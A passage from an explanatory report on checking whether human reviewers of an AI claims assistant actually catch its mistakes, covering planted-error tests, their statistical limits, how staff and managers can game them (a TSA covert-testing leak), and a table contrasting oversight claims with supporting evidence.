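Staff may reasonably see planted errors as a trap. An employer can reduce this concern by telling staff that tests take place, though not when, and by using the results to improve working conditions. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies only when this doesn't harm operators' performance or affect the public, and wants failures to lead to a review of the system instead of a search for scapegoats.

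The numbers are also a poor basis for disciplining individual handlers. If four handlers shared the insurer's 200 planted errors, each would see about 50. A handler who caught 45% could have a true rate from about 31% to 59%, so a ranking of the four would depend heavily on luck.

People at every level can game a test. Screeners can learn what planted images look like, and managers can warn their staff. In April 2006, a TSA office emailed about 388 users a description of undercover testers and their methods, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). A senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it, and nobody told the investigators about it, though they had 11 airports left to test. The TSA denied that the email had compromised the tests.

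The GAO reports that later TSA guidance told airports to vary the time and day of tests and not to recruit testers from the airport being tested. The insurer could similarly keep team leaders out of the planning and avoid reusing planted claims.

Some employers may hope that planted errors will also keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search for simple shapes that stood in for tumours, and added many extra images that always contained a target. This produced more hits than having two people check each image, but also more false alarms, and volunteers did not become convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets. The paper cites two earlier studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who look for cervical cancer, in which short bursts of frequent targets did improve that ability.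 Until there is better evidence, it is safer to use planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to rely on them to keep reviewers alert.

The most serious limit is that a test covers only the errors somebody thought to plant. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different things than AI does, but an insurer that plants only wrong amounts won't learn whether its handlers notice a missing document.

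An average can also obscure a type of error that reviewers usually miss. The insurer's 45% could come from catching 80 of 100 wrong amounts but only ten of 100 missing documents. The auditor should report each type separately and consider how much harm it does. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so ten wrongful refusals may matter more than 80 small underpayments.

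Testers can choose the wrong risks even when a list of the right ones exists. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but the GAO found that only one of the 30 test scenarios the TSA's security operations office planned for the following year used such a lane. Re-examining a random sample of approved claims can reveal kinds of error that nobody planted, if they are common enough to appear in the sample. No affordable test will show how well people catch very rare and costly errors, so the insurer needs to limit what the assistant can do.

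### Claims and evidence

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Signs that it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| "A person reviews every decision" | Review times for approvals and refusals, and observation of what reviewers open | Too little time to read the file, or approvals in batches |
| "Our reviewers catch the AI's mistakes" | A recent catch rate on planted errors, with the rate of wrongly changed outputs | Only an override rate or training certificates |
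| "Our staff can overrule the AI" | Overrides with specific reasons, from many reviewers | No overrides of a system that is known to make mistakes |
| "Your feedback improves the product" | A sample of corrections traced to dated changes and later tests | A count of clicks or messages |
| "You can ask for a human decision" | Response times, the share of decisions changed, and proof that a different person looks again | A low number of appeals offered as proof that customers are satisfied |
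| "We test our human oversight" | Results from outside testers, with an owner and a deadline for each problem | Secret results, or old problems with nobody responsible |
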